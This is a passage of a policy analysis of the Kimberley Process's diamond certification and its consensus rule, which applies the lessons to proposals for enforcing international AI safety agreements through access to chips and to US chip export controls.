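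The known taxes on diamonds were small compared with the rebels' other income. Flights reached Sam-Ouandja almost every week, so landing fees would have brought in around $5,000 a year. The guards' pay and any direct sales of diamonds would add to that figure, perhaps by a lot. Former Seleka forces collected about $150,000 a year from the gold mine at Ndassima, and a similar sum from the coffee trade. Armed groups also taxed everyone who passed through their checkpoints. "The roadblocks do not select whether you are carrying gold or diamonds or bananas", a mining expert told Beevor. A ban on one commodity can't do much to reduce income from roadblocks, and gold had no equivalent of the Kimberley Process to keep it off the market.

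### Certification and armed conflict across Africa

The most favourable evidence for the scheme comes from economists who looked at the whole continent. Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator. They identified 689 squares where river diamonds were likely, by following rivers downstream from the kinds of rock in which diamonds form. This avoids relying on records of actual mining, which are unreliable and which war itself can change. They then compared battles in these squares with battles elsewhere from 1997 to 2013. Their basic model is:

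Yᵢₜ = α + Σₖ βₖ(Dᵢ × Pₖ) + φₜ + δᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is 1 if square i had at least one battle in year t, and 0 otherwise. Dᵢ marks the diamond squares, Pₖ marks the four-year period, α is a constant and εᵢₜ is the error. The term φₜ removes changes common to all of Africa in a given year, and δᵢ removes the effect of each square's permanent features, such as its terrain. Each βₖ measures how much the gap in the likelihood of a battle between diamond squares and the rest had changed since 2001, the year before governments began to put the scheme into practice.

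Before the scheme, 8.6% of diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6% of the others. In 2002–2005 the likelihood of a battle in diamond squares fell by 5.5 percentage points relative to the rest, more than half the original rate. The relative fall was 6.5 to 7.2 points in the two later periods. A second conflict database gave a similar result. Squares suited to gold mining showed no such change, so fighters who lost their diamond income don't seem to have moved to gold areas in large numbers, at least up to 2013.

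The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, just as the measured effect begins, which raises doubts about how much of that effect the scheme caused. When Binzel and colleagues left out both countries, the effect for 2002–2005 fell by about half and was only weakly significant, though reductions of 4.0 and 4.5 points remained in the later periods. They also allowed each country to follow its own path from year to year, and still found reductions of 4.5 and 3.7 points in the first two periods. This second check removes the effect of a peace deal that calmed a whole country evenly, but not of one that mainly calmed the diamond fields because the fighting had been there.

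The results also depend on fighting in the other squares, which began to increase in the mid-to-late 2000s. That increase accounts for at least some of the larger effect in later years. The researchers suggest that it had nothing to do with diamonds. If some rebels had instead moved there from the diamond fields, the method would count the move as a reduction in conflict.

Binzel and colleagues estimate the effect of introducing certification across the continent, including any good behaviour that the threat of exclusion encouraged. They did not distinguish members of the scheme from outsiders, because countries choose whether to join. Their data end in 2013, seven months into the Central African suspension, so these results do not measure the effect of suspending a country.

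Binzel and colleagues explain that earlier research on the scheme had given mixed results. Heffernan (2016) compared diamond-producing countries with an artificial control group built from other countries and found less conflict. Berman and others (2017) found no substantial effect, but they studied industrial mines, while rebels mostly exploited diamonds that people dug by hand. Research on an American law that made companies disclose their use of minerals from the Congo region is also divided. One study found less violence, while others found no overall effect or more violence.

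### Comparing the evidence with the case histories

Losing its market may not have been what persuaded the Republic of Congo to reform, although its fairly quick return looked like a success for firm exclusion. Lebanese customs records suggest that it could still sell diamonds for part of its time outside the scheme. Venezuela's returns fit the earlier account better, since they show no exports after the country regained legal access in 2016.

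The evidence on smuggling supports the participants who argued in 2024 that the Central African suspension wasn't working, but the evidence on what would happen once it ended is much less encouraging. The eight reopened districts had historically supplied 65–75% of the country's diamonds, which would have been roughly 240,000 to 275,000 carats of its 2012 exports. In 2022, three years after the scheme dropped the advance approvals that traders complained about, they exported 118,044 carats, at most half that amount. Smugglers had established buyers and routes while the legal trade was closed, and they kept many of them after it reopened.

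Certification and suspension give governments different incentives, which may explain why the continent-wide findings seem to clash with the Central African case, where fighting continued for years under a ban. A government with certified exports collects tax on stones that pass through its own offices, so it has a reason to stop rebels from selling elsewhere. A suspended government has no legal exports to protect, so it may have less reason to chase smugglers, just when the other participants need it to.

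## Theory and arguments on deciding by consensus

The Kimberley Process has only ever decided by consensus, so its record can't show how another rule would have worked. Economic theory gives some idea, by helping to explain why countries stay in an arrangement that penalises outsiders and why governments that can't force each other to obey might sensibly give each member a veto.

### What keeps countries in a trade club

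Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied how to get countries to cut carbon emissions when each would rather let the others pay. Without penalties for countries that stay out, agreements attract very few members. In his simplest model, ten identical countries settle into five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. He proposes a club whose members keep a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members.

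He tested the idea in a computer model of 15 countries and regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. In one example, where the other rich countries had already joined, the United States lost $8.2 billion a year by joining a club without tariffs but gained $44.1 billion by joining one with a 4% tariff.

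The diamond ban gives countries a similar reason to join, and nearly every country with a significant diamond trade has joined. But Nordhaus assumes that members profit from penalising outsiders, because a small tariff improves the terms on which they trade. A diamond ban earns importers nothing and deprives their cutting factories of stones. Nordhaus points out that European sanctions on Russian energy companies would also hurt European consumers, and a ban on a large diamond producer is much more like those sanctions than like his tariff.

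He also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid it. In the Kimberley Process, a penalised country's friends can retaliate by blocking whatever the other side wants next. His tariff also covers all of a country's exports, whereas the Kimberley ban covers one commodity, which is why it put so little pressure on Venezuela.

The most important difference is that members of the climate club never vote on punishing anyone. A country either keeps the minimum carbon price or pays the tariff. So while Nordhaus's model helps explain why countries join the Kimberley Process, it has no equivalent of a member that breaks the rules, keeps its seat and objects to its own suspension.

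### Why unanimity can be the best workable rule

Most models of voting assume that the losing side obeys. Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, dropped that assumption and found that unanimity is then often the best rule available.

In the model, N governments face a series of yes-or-no decisions about acting together, for example on a common standard. The action works only if every government takes part, and each then receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a government c if it favours the action and C if it opposes it, where c < B < C. Each government knows only its own cost. The governments vote, and each then decides whether to do what the group chose.

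If a court could enforce the result, the best rule would usually be some form of majority. The group should act when its supporters' gains outweigh its opponents' losses, which happens once the number in favour reaches N × (C − B)/(C − c), rounded up. Without a court, an outvoted government has to be willing to obey. Refusing saves it C − B now but costs it the benefits of future cooperation, so it obeys only if:

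C − B ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × U

Here U is the average benefit a member expects from each future decision. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives to the next decision compared with this one. It is low when governments are unstable or the organisation rarely decides anything.

In an invented example, three governments have B = 1, c = 0.5 and C = 1.6, and each is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. The best enforceable rule is two votes out of three, which gives each member an average of 0.1125 per decision. An outvoted government saves 0.6 by refusing, so the rule survives only if δ is at least 0.84. Under unanimity each member averages only 0.0625, but the rule needs no enforcement because no government has to act against its own interests.

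In this model, raising the majority threshold doesn't help, because an outvoted government gains as much by disobeying a 75% vote as a 51% vote. Maggi and Morelli also found that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to want the same things, since future cooperation is then worth more to them. Under some conditions, an organisation does best by requiring unanimity on sensitive questions and a majority on technical ones.

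The Kimberley Process fits the central assumption well. Nobody can force Indian customs officers to turn away a parcel, and participants meet only about twice a year, which makes δ lower. Other assumptions fit less well:

- **Not knowing who will lose.** Governments in the model choose the rule before they know which side of future disputes they will be on. In 2002 a rich importer with good customs controls could already guess that it would seldom be the accused, and a producer with thousands of informal diggers could guess the opposite.
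- **Everyone must take part.** A suspension still hurts if one small importer ignores it. Maggi and Morelli allow for this in a variation where willing members act without the rest, much as the G7 did over Russia. But they assume that those who stay out get none of the benefit, whereas a buyer that ignores a diamond ban may get the banned stones at a discount.
- **Disagreement leaves everyone as they were.** Unanimity protects members in the model from costs they haven't accepted. It gives no such protection to a suspended country that can't win consensus for its return.

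Later work is less favourable to unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, studied negotiators who can announce in advance that they will reject any offer below a certain level. Under unanimity, an inefficient outcome is always possible, but an efficient one is possible only if such announcements are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. The Kimberley Process has 60 participants, and many of their delegates arrive with instructions from home.

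### Illustration 1: the chance that nobody objects

Suppose the scheme's participants, of which there were 49 in 2010, are considering a suspension and the accused country stays silent. If each of the other 48 independently has a chance p of objecting, the chance of consensus is (1 − p)⁴⁸. This is 38% if p is 2%, and 0.6% if p is 10%. With today's 59 other participants, these figures fall to 30% and 0.2%.

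Under a 75% majority rule, 36 of the 48 voters must support a proposal, so it can pass with up to 12 objections. If each voter had a 10% chance of objecting, about five would object on average, and the proposal would pass 99.9% of the time, provided everyone else voted for it.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because governments watch what their allies do, as the two camps in the Marange dispute showed. Suppose instead that the 48 form six blocs of eight, each with a 10% chance of objecting as a group.

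| Assumption | Chance of consensus | Chance of a 75% majority |
|---|---|---|
| 48 independent participants, 2% chance each | 38% | over 99.9% |
| 48 independent participants, 10% chance each | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| Six blocs of eight, 10% chance each | 53% | 89% |

Blocs make consensus much more likely, because only six groups have to refrain from objecting instead of 48 governments. They make a 75% vote less reliable, because any two blocs can defeat it. But if one bloc is certain to defend the accused country, consensus becomes impossible, while a 75% vote still passes 59% of the time. The case for voting therefore depends more on whether the accused country has committed allies than on the number of participants.

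### Illustration 2: when the threat of exclusion deters

A government tempted to break the rules might weigh its gain, g, against what it expects to lose. Exclusion deters it when:

q(1 − s)L > g

Here q is the chance of exclusion, s is the share of trade that leaks, and L is the loss from full exclusion. If L = 100 and s = 0.3, the expected loss is 63 when q = 0.9 and 7 when q = 0.1. A government that stood to gain 20 by cheating would obey in the first case and cheat in the second. It would be deterred only if it expected at least a 29% chance of exclusion.

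Leakage can stop even a very credible threat from deterring cheating. If s rises to 0.8, the expected loss at q = 0.9 is 18, so the same government cheats.

Requiring consensus makes a country's exclusion less likely, but it may also make the country expect a longer one, because it would need everyone's agreement to return. The added length probably doesn't deter governments enough to make up for the lower chance of exclusion. A government that might fall next year cares little about the eighth year of a ban, and a long ban gives smugglers time to build up their routes.

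The formula also assumes that everyone in a government has the same financial interests. The treasury loses tax on every smuggled stone, so its s is close to zero. But an official who takes a cut from smugglers may gain from exclusion, in which case no value of q will deter him.

### The case for voting

Ian Smillie set out the fullest proposal for reform in *Paddles for Kimberley* (2010), a background paper for a workshop held alongside the Tel Aviv meeting of June 2010, with sponsorship from Partnership Africa Canada. He recounts that the scheme's negotiators had foreseen deadlock. A draft of August 2001 provided for a simple majority vote when consensus failed, and a larger majority, its size left blank, for certain listed matters. The negotiators couldn't agree on a voting procedure and settled for consultations by the Chair.

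Smillie wanted to restore the draft clause and fill in the blank. Participants would still seek consensus, but if they failed to reach it, a simple majority of those present and voting would decide most questions. Suspensions, changes to the list of participants and other measures against non-compliance would need a 75% majority.

Smillie argued that consensus works in groups whose members trust each other, have a skilled facilitator and can change their minds. Kimberley delegates often can't change their minds because they represent governments. Consensus also rewards the least accommodating member. In 2009, Smillie reports, Venezuela and Zimbabwe each insisted on removing all mention of their own country from the scheme's draft UN resolution, and China insisted on removing references to human rights. The General Assembly passed a text that left out the scheme's main problems of the previous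 two years.

Eli Izhakoff, president of the industry's World Diamond Council, said consensus had helped hold the coalition together but let one participant block progress without giving a reason. He suggested that a majority of two-thirds or 75% might be "a viable solution", according to IRIN's *The Blood Diamond is Making a Comeback* (2010). Three years later, critics still warned that the scheme was putting consensus ahead of reform and risked "sleep-walking into irrelevance", in the words of Creamer Media's *The Kimberley Process Risks becoming irrelevant to cogent concerns* (2013).

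Voting would not reliably have produced the results these reformers wanted. At Tel Aviv, the governments opposing Zimbabwe's exports would have needed 13 votes out of 49 to stop a 75% majority, and accounts of the meeting name only four opponents. Smillie's rule might well have reopened Marange more than a year earlier. The African definition of conflict diamonds, which 30 countries endorsed and six rejected, would have won 83% of the vote in 2025 if the rest had abstained. The EU would cast only one vote in 60, so European governments in particular should be wary of giving up their veto.

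Some campaigners also had doubts about majority voting. Annie Dunnebacke of Global Witness told IRIN that adopting it outright could leave civil society "without a voice", and preferred to limit it to specific issues such as non-compliance. NGOs have no vote, but under consensus they can stop a bad decision by persuading one government to object, whereas under majority rule they would have to persuade many. Her compromise, however, would bring majority voting to the most sensitive question the scheme faces, and in Maggi and Morelli's model, outvoted governments have the strongest reason to disobey on such questions.

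### The defence of consensus

Ahmed bin Sulayem, who chaired the scheme during the 2025 deadlock, concedes that consensus can be slow, but in *Indispensable integrity* calls it "a necessary feature" of an international agreement. Governments accepted the scheme's rules voluntarily, and on this view a majority has no right to impose new obligations on the rest.

Distrust makes that argument more persuasive to many African governments. According to *A Diamantine Struggle*, a study of the attempts to redefine conflict diamonds, a parallel dispute over sanctions led to accusations that Western participants had neo-colonial motives, which influenced how many African states saw the new definition. SALO's *Building Regional and International Consensus in Southern Africa* (2013) refers to a "pretext for regime change" in a passage on the same debate. A government that fears such a pretext will want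 a veto even if it has nothing to hide at its own mines.

Sovereignty is a good reason to require consensus for making new rules, but a weaker reason to require it for applying rules that a country has already accepted. Maggi and Morelli note that the WTO's unanimity rule covers rule-making but not dispute settlement. The Kimberley Process requires consensus both to make rules and to apply them. Importing countries also exercise their sovereignty when they refuse to buy another country's diamonds.

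The best argument for consensus is probably that it keeps membership broad. The scheme's ban works because nearly everyone takes part, and some governments might never have joined if others could outvote them. Nordhaus's results show how a stricter club can achieve less. When he raised the target carbon price from $50 to $100, most regions preferred to stay out and pay the tariff. So few members were left to charge the tariff that the penalty was weak, and at medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. Similarly, if tougher rules drove several large traders out of the diamond scheme, it could be left with a smaller market to withhold.

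Only some countries pose a serious risk of leaving. International Crisis Group thought the scheme eased pressure on Zimbabwe partly to keep it as a member, since inspectors could monitor Marange only while the government agreed to take part. Zimbabwe could credibly threaten to leave because it had a large new diamond field and willing buyers in Asia. A small producer that left would mostly shut itself out of the diamond trade.

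Maggi and Morelli suggest, without working it out formally, that it may be best to give vetoes only to members powerful enough to do without the organisation. In the diamond trade that might mean India, Russia and a few others. Such a rule would match the balance of power, but it would protect the countries whose violations matter most. The other participants would also have to agree to give up their own vetoes to adopt it.

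### Rules between consensus and majority voting

The mildest reform would be to ignore the accused country's objection. This fits Maggi and Morelli's reasoning quite well, because a suspension depends mainly on importers, who can turn away a country's diamonds without its cooperation. Overruling a major importer such as India would be far riskier. But the reform would do little against a country whose allies also object. Zimbabwe's neighbours blocked its full suspension in 2009, so removing Zimbabwe's own veto would have changed nothing. The reform would mainly affect isolated countries, and the scheme has already excluded some of those.

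Automatic triggers would do more, because participants would not have to decide each case. They could agree, for instance, that any country missing four quarterly reports in a row cannot trade certified diamonds until it files them. That rule would have excluded Venezuela by mid-2006, two years before it suspended itself. A similar trigger could apply to a country that certifies far more diamonds than it mines and imports, as the Republic of Congo did.

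Triggers can only respond to things officials can count, so they would have missed what soldiers did at Marange. They would also give governments a reason to file invented figures on time. They might penalize a poor country because its statistics office is understaffed, so a short grace period and some technical help would be sensible.

An expiry date makes a suspension easier to accept, but it also reduces the loss the suspension causes, so deterrence improves only if q rises enough to offset the fall in L. In the second illustration, an indefinite suspension with a 10% chance of happening produced an expected loss of 7. If a one-year suspension caused a loss of only 30 but had a 50% chance of happening, the expected loss would be 10.5. But a fixed one-year suspension of the Central African Republic would have ended in May 2014, while militias were still taxing the mines.

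Participants could instead tie the end of a suspension to an independent finding that the country has fixed its controls. Smillie wanted outside experts to replace the scheme's peer reviews, which usually took about three days. He writes that a team of nine in Guinea spent less than two hours outside the capital and took more than a year to finish its report.

Independent findings would resolve little if participants could still ignore them, as both camps did over Marange. A finding has to take effect unless participants agree to overturn it. The Central African zones came close to this arrangement, because findings there could open or close a district without a Plenary decision.

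Any of these designs would need consensus to become a general rule, but participants have more leverage when a country needs something from them. The Central African government accepted the zones because its whole trade was already suspended. Participants could ask new applicants and returning countries to accept triggers and independent findings as a condition of entry. These conditions would not apply to established members such as Russia for years, but those members would not have to give up anything at the start.

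## Proposals to enforce AI rules through access to computing power

A new agreement could set its penalties before any state joins, when no government yet has a violation to defend. Since 2023, researchers have drafted several agreements that would make access to AI chips depend on following safety rules. Most of the drafts specify what members must do and which goods they could lose, but are much vaguer about who would decide to cut a member off and how it could return.

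### Certifying governments

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify governments rather than companies. Governments would regulate the AI companies on their own territory, and the IAIO would judge whether each government's laws and enforcement met an agreed minimum. The scheme covers only civilian AI, not systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

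To earn a certificate, a government might have to require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps chips perform). Companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need licences. A licensed data centre would have to account for every such chip it bought, report customers who trained frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), and refuse to sell computing power to unlicensed companies.

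The IAIO would check whether these rules existed and whether they worked. The Kimberley Process skipped the second check when it admitted the Republic of Congo in 2003 on the basis of its paperwork. A government without the staff to supervise AI companies could ask the IAIO to monitor them on its behalf, though it would still have to punish violations itself.

Certified states could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to an uncertified country, and refuse to import products made with its AI. If a carmaker used an AI model trained in an uncertified country, certified states could turn away its cars. The import ban looks much harder to apply than the export ban, because a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car which AI model was used to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the law on export controls would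 have to develop further.

In a stronger version of the scheme, a state would have to write both bans into its own law before the IAIO would certify it. The bans would then apply in every member state as soon as a country lost its certificate, without a separate decision like a Kimberley suspension. According to the proposal, enforcement "becomes the default outcome", and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The arrangement could break down, though, if one large market left and others followed.

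The Kimberley Process needed a waiver from the World Trade Organization, but Trager and colleagues think AI trade restrictions could probably rely on the existing exceptions for public safety and national security. A restriction might still have to pass a "necessity test", which depends partly on whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A government that lost access to chips over a minor fault in its licensing law would have a decent case that a milder measure was available.

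### Coalitions of chip suppliers

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from the countries that already control the supply. By his account, the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. He proposes that they form the core of an agreement open to most states willing to accept three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home so that it meets common safety standards;
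- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with poorer members;
- to keep outsiders from undercutting the other two, chiefly through export controls on chips and perhaps on cloud computing.

Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess one another, as Kimberley participants do. O'Keefe expects the most influential states to use their intelligence services and diplomats as well. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier AI hardware and software.

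The benefits could include cheap access to AI models, computing capacity set aside for running them, technical help or cash. O'Keefe warns that if these are too generous, a state could collect chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then withdraw and keep them. He wants designers to find technical and political ways to prevent this, but doesn't suggest any.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) borrows more directly from nuclear policy. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members restrict exports of nuclear material to states that haven't met the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The paper's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports of large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips in the same way. Members would regulate frontier AI and track their own chips, and a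 new International AI Agency would help set the safeguards and monitor compliance.

Under his proposal, governments would first give each chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for any chip that went missing, and require security features on the chips. Last, they would penalize states outside the new agency by withholding chips from them. This order seems sensible, since a government that doesn't know where its chips are can't reliably deny them to anyone.

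A cut-off under this agreement would stop a country from buying new chips but leave it with the ones it already had. Belfield thinks that is enough because older chips fall behind newer ones within years or even months. But a government that expected to lose access would have a reason to buy heavily first, and a country that had just filled its data centres might be little affected for a year or so.

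Governments have begun to build coalitions around AI as well. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Their dispute over the Kimberley chair suggests they might still disagree on whom to penalise.

### An agreement led by the United States and China

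In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose stopping frontier AI development altogether. The institute, based in California, has long warned that AI much smarter than humans could kill everyone. The draft treaty would bind the United States and China first, then as many other countries as possible.

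Members would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Many recent models exceed the upper limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that could make dangerous systems possible with less computation.

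A technical body would coordinate the checks, but the draft also supports independent verification by the United States and China, because neither would trust the other's word. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres using purchase records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers.

Under the draft agreement, countries that didn't join couldn't obtain the relevant chips or the equipment to make them. Members would keep their chips and could go on running existing AI, but joining would not entitle them to train more powerful systems. If export controls failed, members could impose economic sanctions and eventually take other steps to disrupt a dangerous project. The draft commits members to a dispute resolution process meant to keep such "Protective Actions" to a minimum.

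Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the restrictions in stages.

### Who would decide to cut a member off

The proposals draw mainly on precedents from aviation, shipping, finance and nuclear power. O'Keefe doesn't mention the Kimberley Process. Among the precedents that Trager and colleagues discuss, the closest to the Kimberley Process is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and requires a documented trail of certified owners. They cite it as an example of how to monitor a product when certified and uncertified goods look the same.

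This choice of models helps explain why voting gets so little attention. In aviation, a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results. The American regulator can then ban a country's airlines from the United States, and other governments make their own decisions, so no one needs to vote on suspending the country from world aviation.

The IAIO would need a way to make collective decisions, because its certificates would trigger bans in many countries at once. Trager and colleagues list several ways to give powerful states more influence, including weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus, but don't choose a voting rule. They seem to favour reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also think consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice. In the Kimberley Process, however,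 it also protected Zimbabwe.

They also don't specify whether a certificate would expire or last until the board revoked it. That choice would determine what happens if the board doesn't act, so it could matter as much as the majority needed to withdraw a certificate.

O'Keefe gives no voting rule for expulsion, but suggests that as allies coordinate more closely on export controls, they may want procedures to restrain the most powerful members from acting alone. Belfield refers to states that are "determined to be compliant", and elsewhere to certification by the new agency, but does not settle whether the agency or its members would make the final decision. The agreement would need active participation from only a few chip-producing countries, so a formal vote of all members might matter less than it does in the diamond trade. If the agency condemned a country and the main supplier kept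 selling to it, the sanction would fail.

Scher and colleagues deliberately keep the number of decision-makers small. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room to add others. A council of two can act much faster than the Kimberley Process's 60 participants. But if it needed both governments to agree, neither could use it against the other, and each would in practice have to rely on its own power to retaliate.

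### Losing part of the supply, and getting it back

Expulsion is a blunt response to a late report or a weak inspection service, but neither the expulsion O'Keefe proposes nor the IAIO's certificate has an intermediate step. One of the models for the IAIO does have one. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or a "black" list.

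An American rule of January 2025 came closer to graded access by dividing countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under arms embargoes such as China and Russia remained barred, and most others fell in between. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it was due to take effect that May. The US government alone assigned countries to the groups, so a country that disliked its place could only lobby Washington.

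Governments could also vary access by the kind of chip. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes that American officials lower the number of chips that buyers in less trusted countries can import under an existing allowance. Those buyers could still import up to the original limit of 1,700 if the extra chips had a "High Security" certificate. A buyer could then regain access by choosing safer hardware, without waiting for its government to change any laws.

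Engineers might eventually build the limits into the hardware. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes chips that check their own compliance with rules that governments have agreed on. Such a chip could block computations above a certain size and still run smaller ones. A government could then lose the ability to train frontier models while its hospitals went on using AI. But the design works only if nobody can bypass the check, even by physically tampering with the chip, and O'Keefe warns that no one yet knows how well such mechanisms would withstand a well-funded adversary. Members would still have to agree on when to tighten or relax the limits.

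The proposals contain even less detail about how a country would return. Belfield writes that exclusion needn't be permanent, because participating states "can reassess" a country that comes into compliance. He sets no deadline for reassessment and doesn't explain how many of those states would have to agree. The Central African Republic was in roughly the same position for eleven years. O'Keefe doesn't discuss return.

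An uncertified country could presumably apply to the IAIO again, though Trager and colleagues don't describe the procedure. They want the organisation to help governments fix their faults, and cite an example from aviation. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Such help would be most useful to a government that wanted to comply but lacked the expertise.

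### Would excluded states build their own supply?

O'Keefe concedes that China is trying to develop a chip industry independent of the allies, and that its success would seriously weaken his plan unless China were admitted. Belfield replied in September 2024 that existing export controls already gave China a reason to do this, and that an independent supply was "years if not decades away". He also thought smuggling was fairly limited.

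Belfield's reply is more convincing for China than for other countries. China was already under the controls, so a new agreement would give it little more reason to build chips. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could still buy chips, and Belfield expects that they might resent new conditions. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) suggests offering foreign governments useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. This might satisfy governments that want better software, but probably not those that fear losing access in a dispute with Washington.

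An excluded country might also learn to do more with the chips it has. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, well below their limit. They would therefore restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Belfield's proposed agreement has no such restriction, and he accepts that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

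### Would the leading supplier exempt itself?

No other member could easily cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design and its allies make. O'Keefe recognises that governments may go easy on their own leading companies, especially for national security reasons, and may be even less willing to regulate AI they develop themselves. He hopes that inspections, peer reviews and pressure from influential states will together be enough. But the United States, the member that critics worry about, is also the most influential, so they can't expect much from that pressure.

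The certification scheme could leave the leading states with less outside scrutiny than other states. Trager and colleagues want each state to inspect its own companies, because international inspectors might learn technical secrets and pass them on. Poorer states would be more likely to ask the IAIO to carry out inspections, since they couldn't afford to do their own. The IAIO could still refuse to certify the United States, but it would have to judge American enforcement largely from information that the US government chose to share.

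Scher and colleagues answer the objection most directly, since their limit on training would apply to American companies too. They list the loss of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks. Including American companies makes the draft fairer than a suppliers' club but also much harder to get through the U.S. Senate.

### Would poorer states see a cartel?

Belfield expects critics to compare his agreement to the NPT, which divides the world into states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. He replies that American controls already affect the worldwide chip market, and that his agreement would at least give countries a way to earn access. But the suppliers imposed those controls, so a government outside the group might see the agreement as an offer to ease a restriction it never accepted.

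Some American policy advice would strengthen that suspicion. CNAS recommends building secure data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards so that they "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A government could follow every safety rule and still face such a limit. Complaints also come from richer countries. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that the American chip industry and some security analysts considered the three-group rule unenforceable, and argues that export controls shouldn't constrain allies.

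O'Keefe's main reply is to share the benefits. He acknowledges that many people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short of their promises, and he wants the recipient states to lead in deciding what the benefits should be. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier AI industries seats on the IAIO's board. They note that a small club of allies could start sooner and share secrets more freely, but they expect outsiders would see its standards as less legitimate and be less likely to follow them.

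## How chip controls have worked and how they differ from the diamond trade

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, without any agreement like those O'Keefe and Belfield propose. These controls are useful evidence of what happens when one government can cut off access by itself. They are weaker evidence of whether the threat of a cut-off makes companies follow safety rules, because they depend mainly on where a company is based, and a Chinese developer can't get the best chips by adopting stricter safety standards.

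### From the first controls to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They limited China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own, and BIS tightened both limits a year later. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work at full speed.

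The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week, in January 2025. One sorted countries into three groups. The other, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), set out the checks that companies that make and package chips must carry out on the designs they receive. These companies must presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless they can show otherwise.

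The three-group rule never went into operation. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement, which took eighteen months.

Meanwhile the administration loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) sets out the terms that followed in January. BIS would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal, as it had before. Shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory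 in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia and its competitor AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. But the approval records, which a House committee released in November, were marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible.

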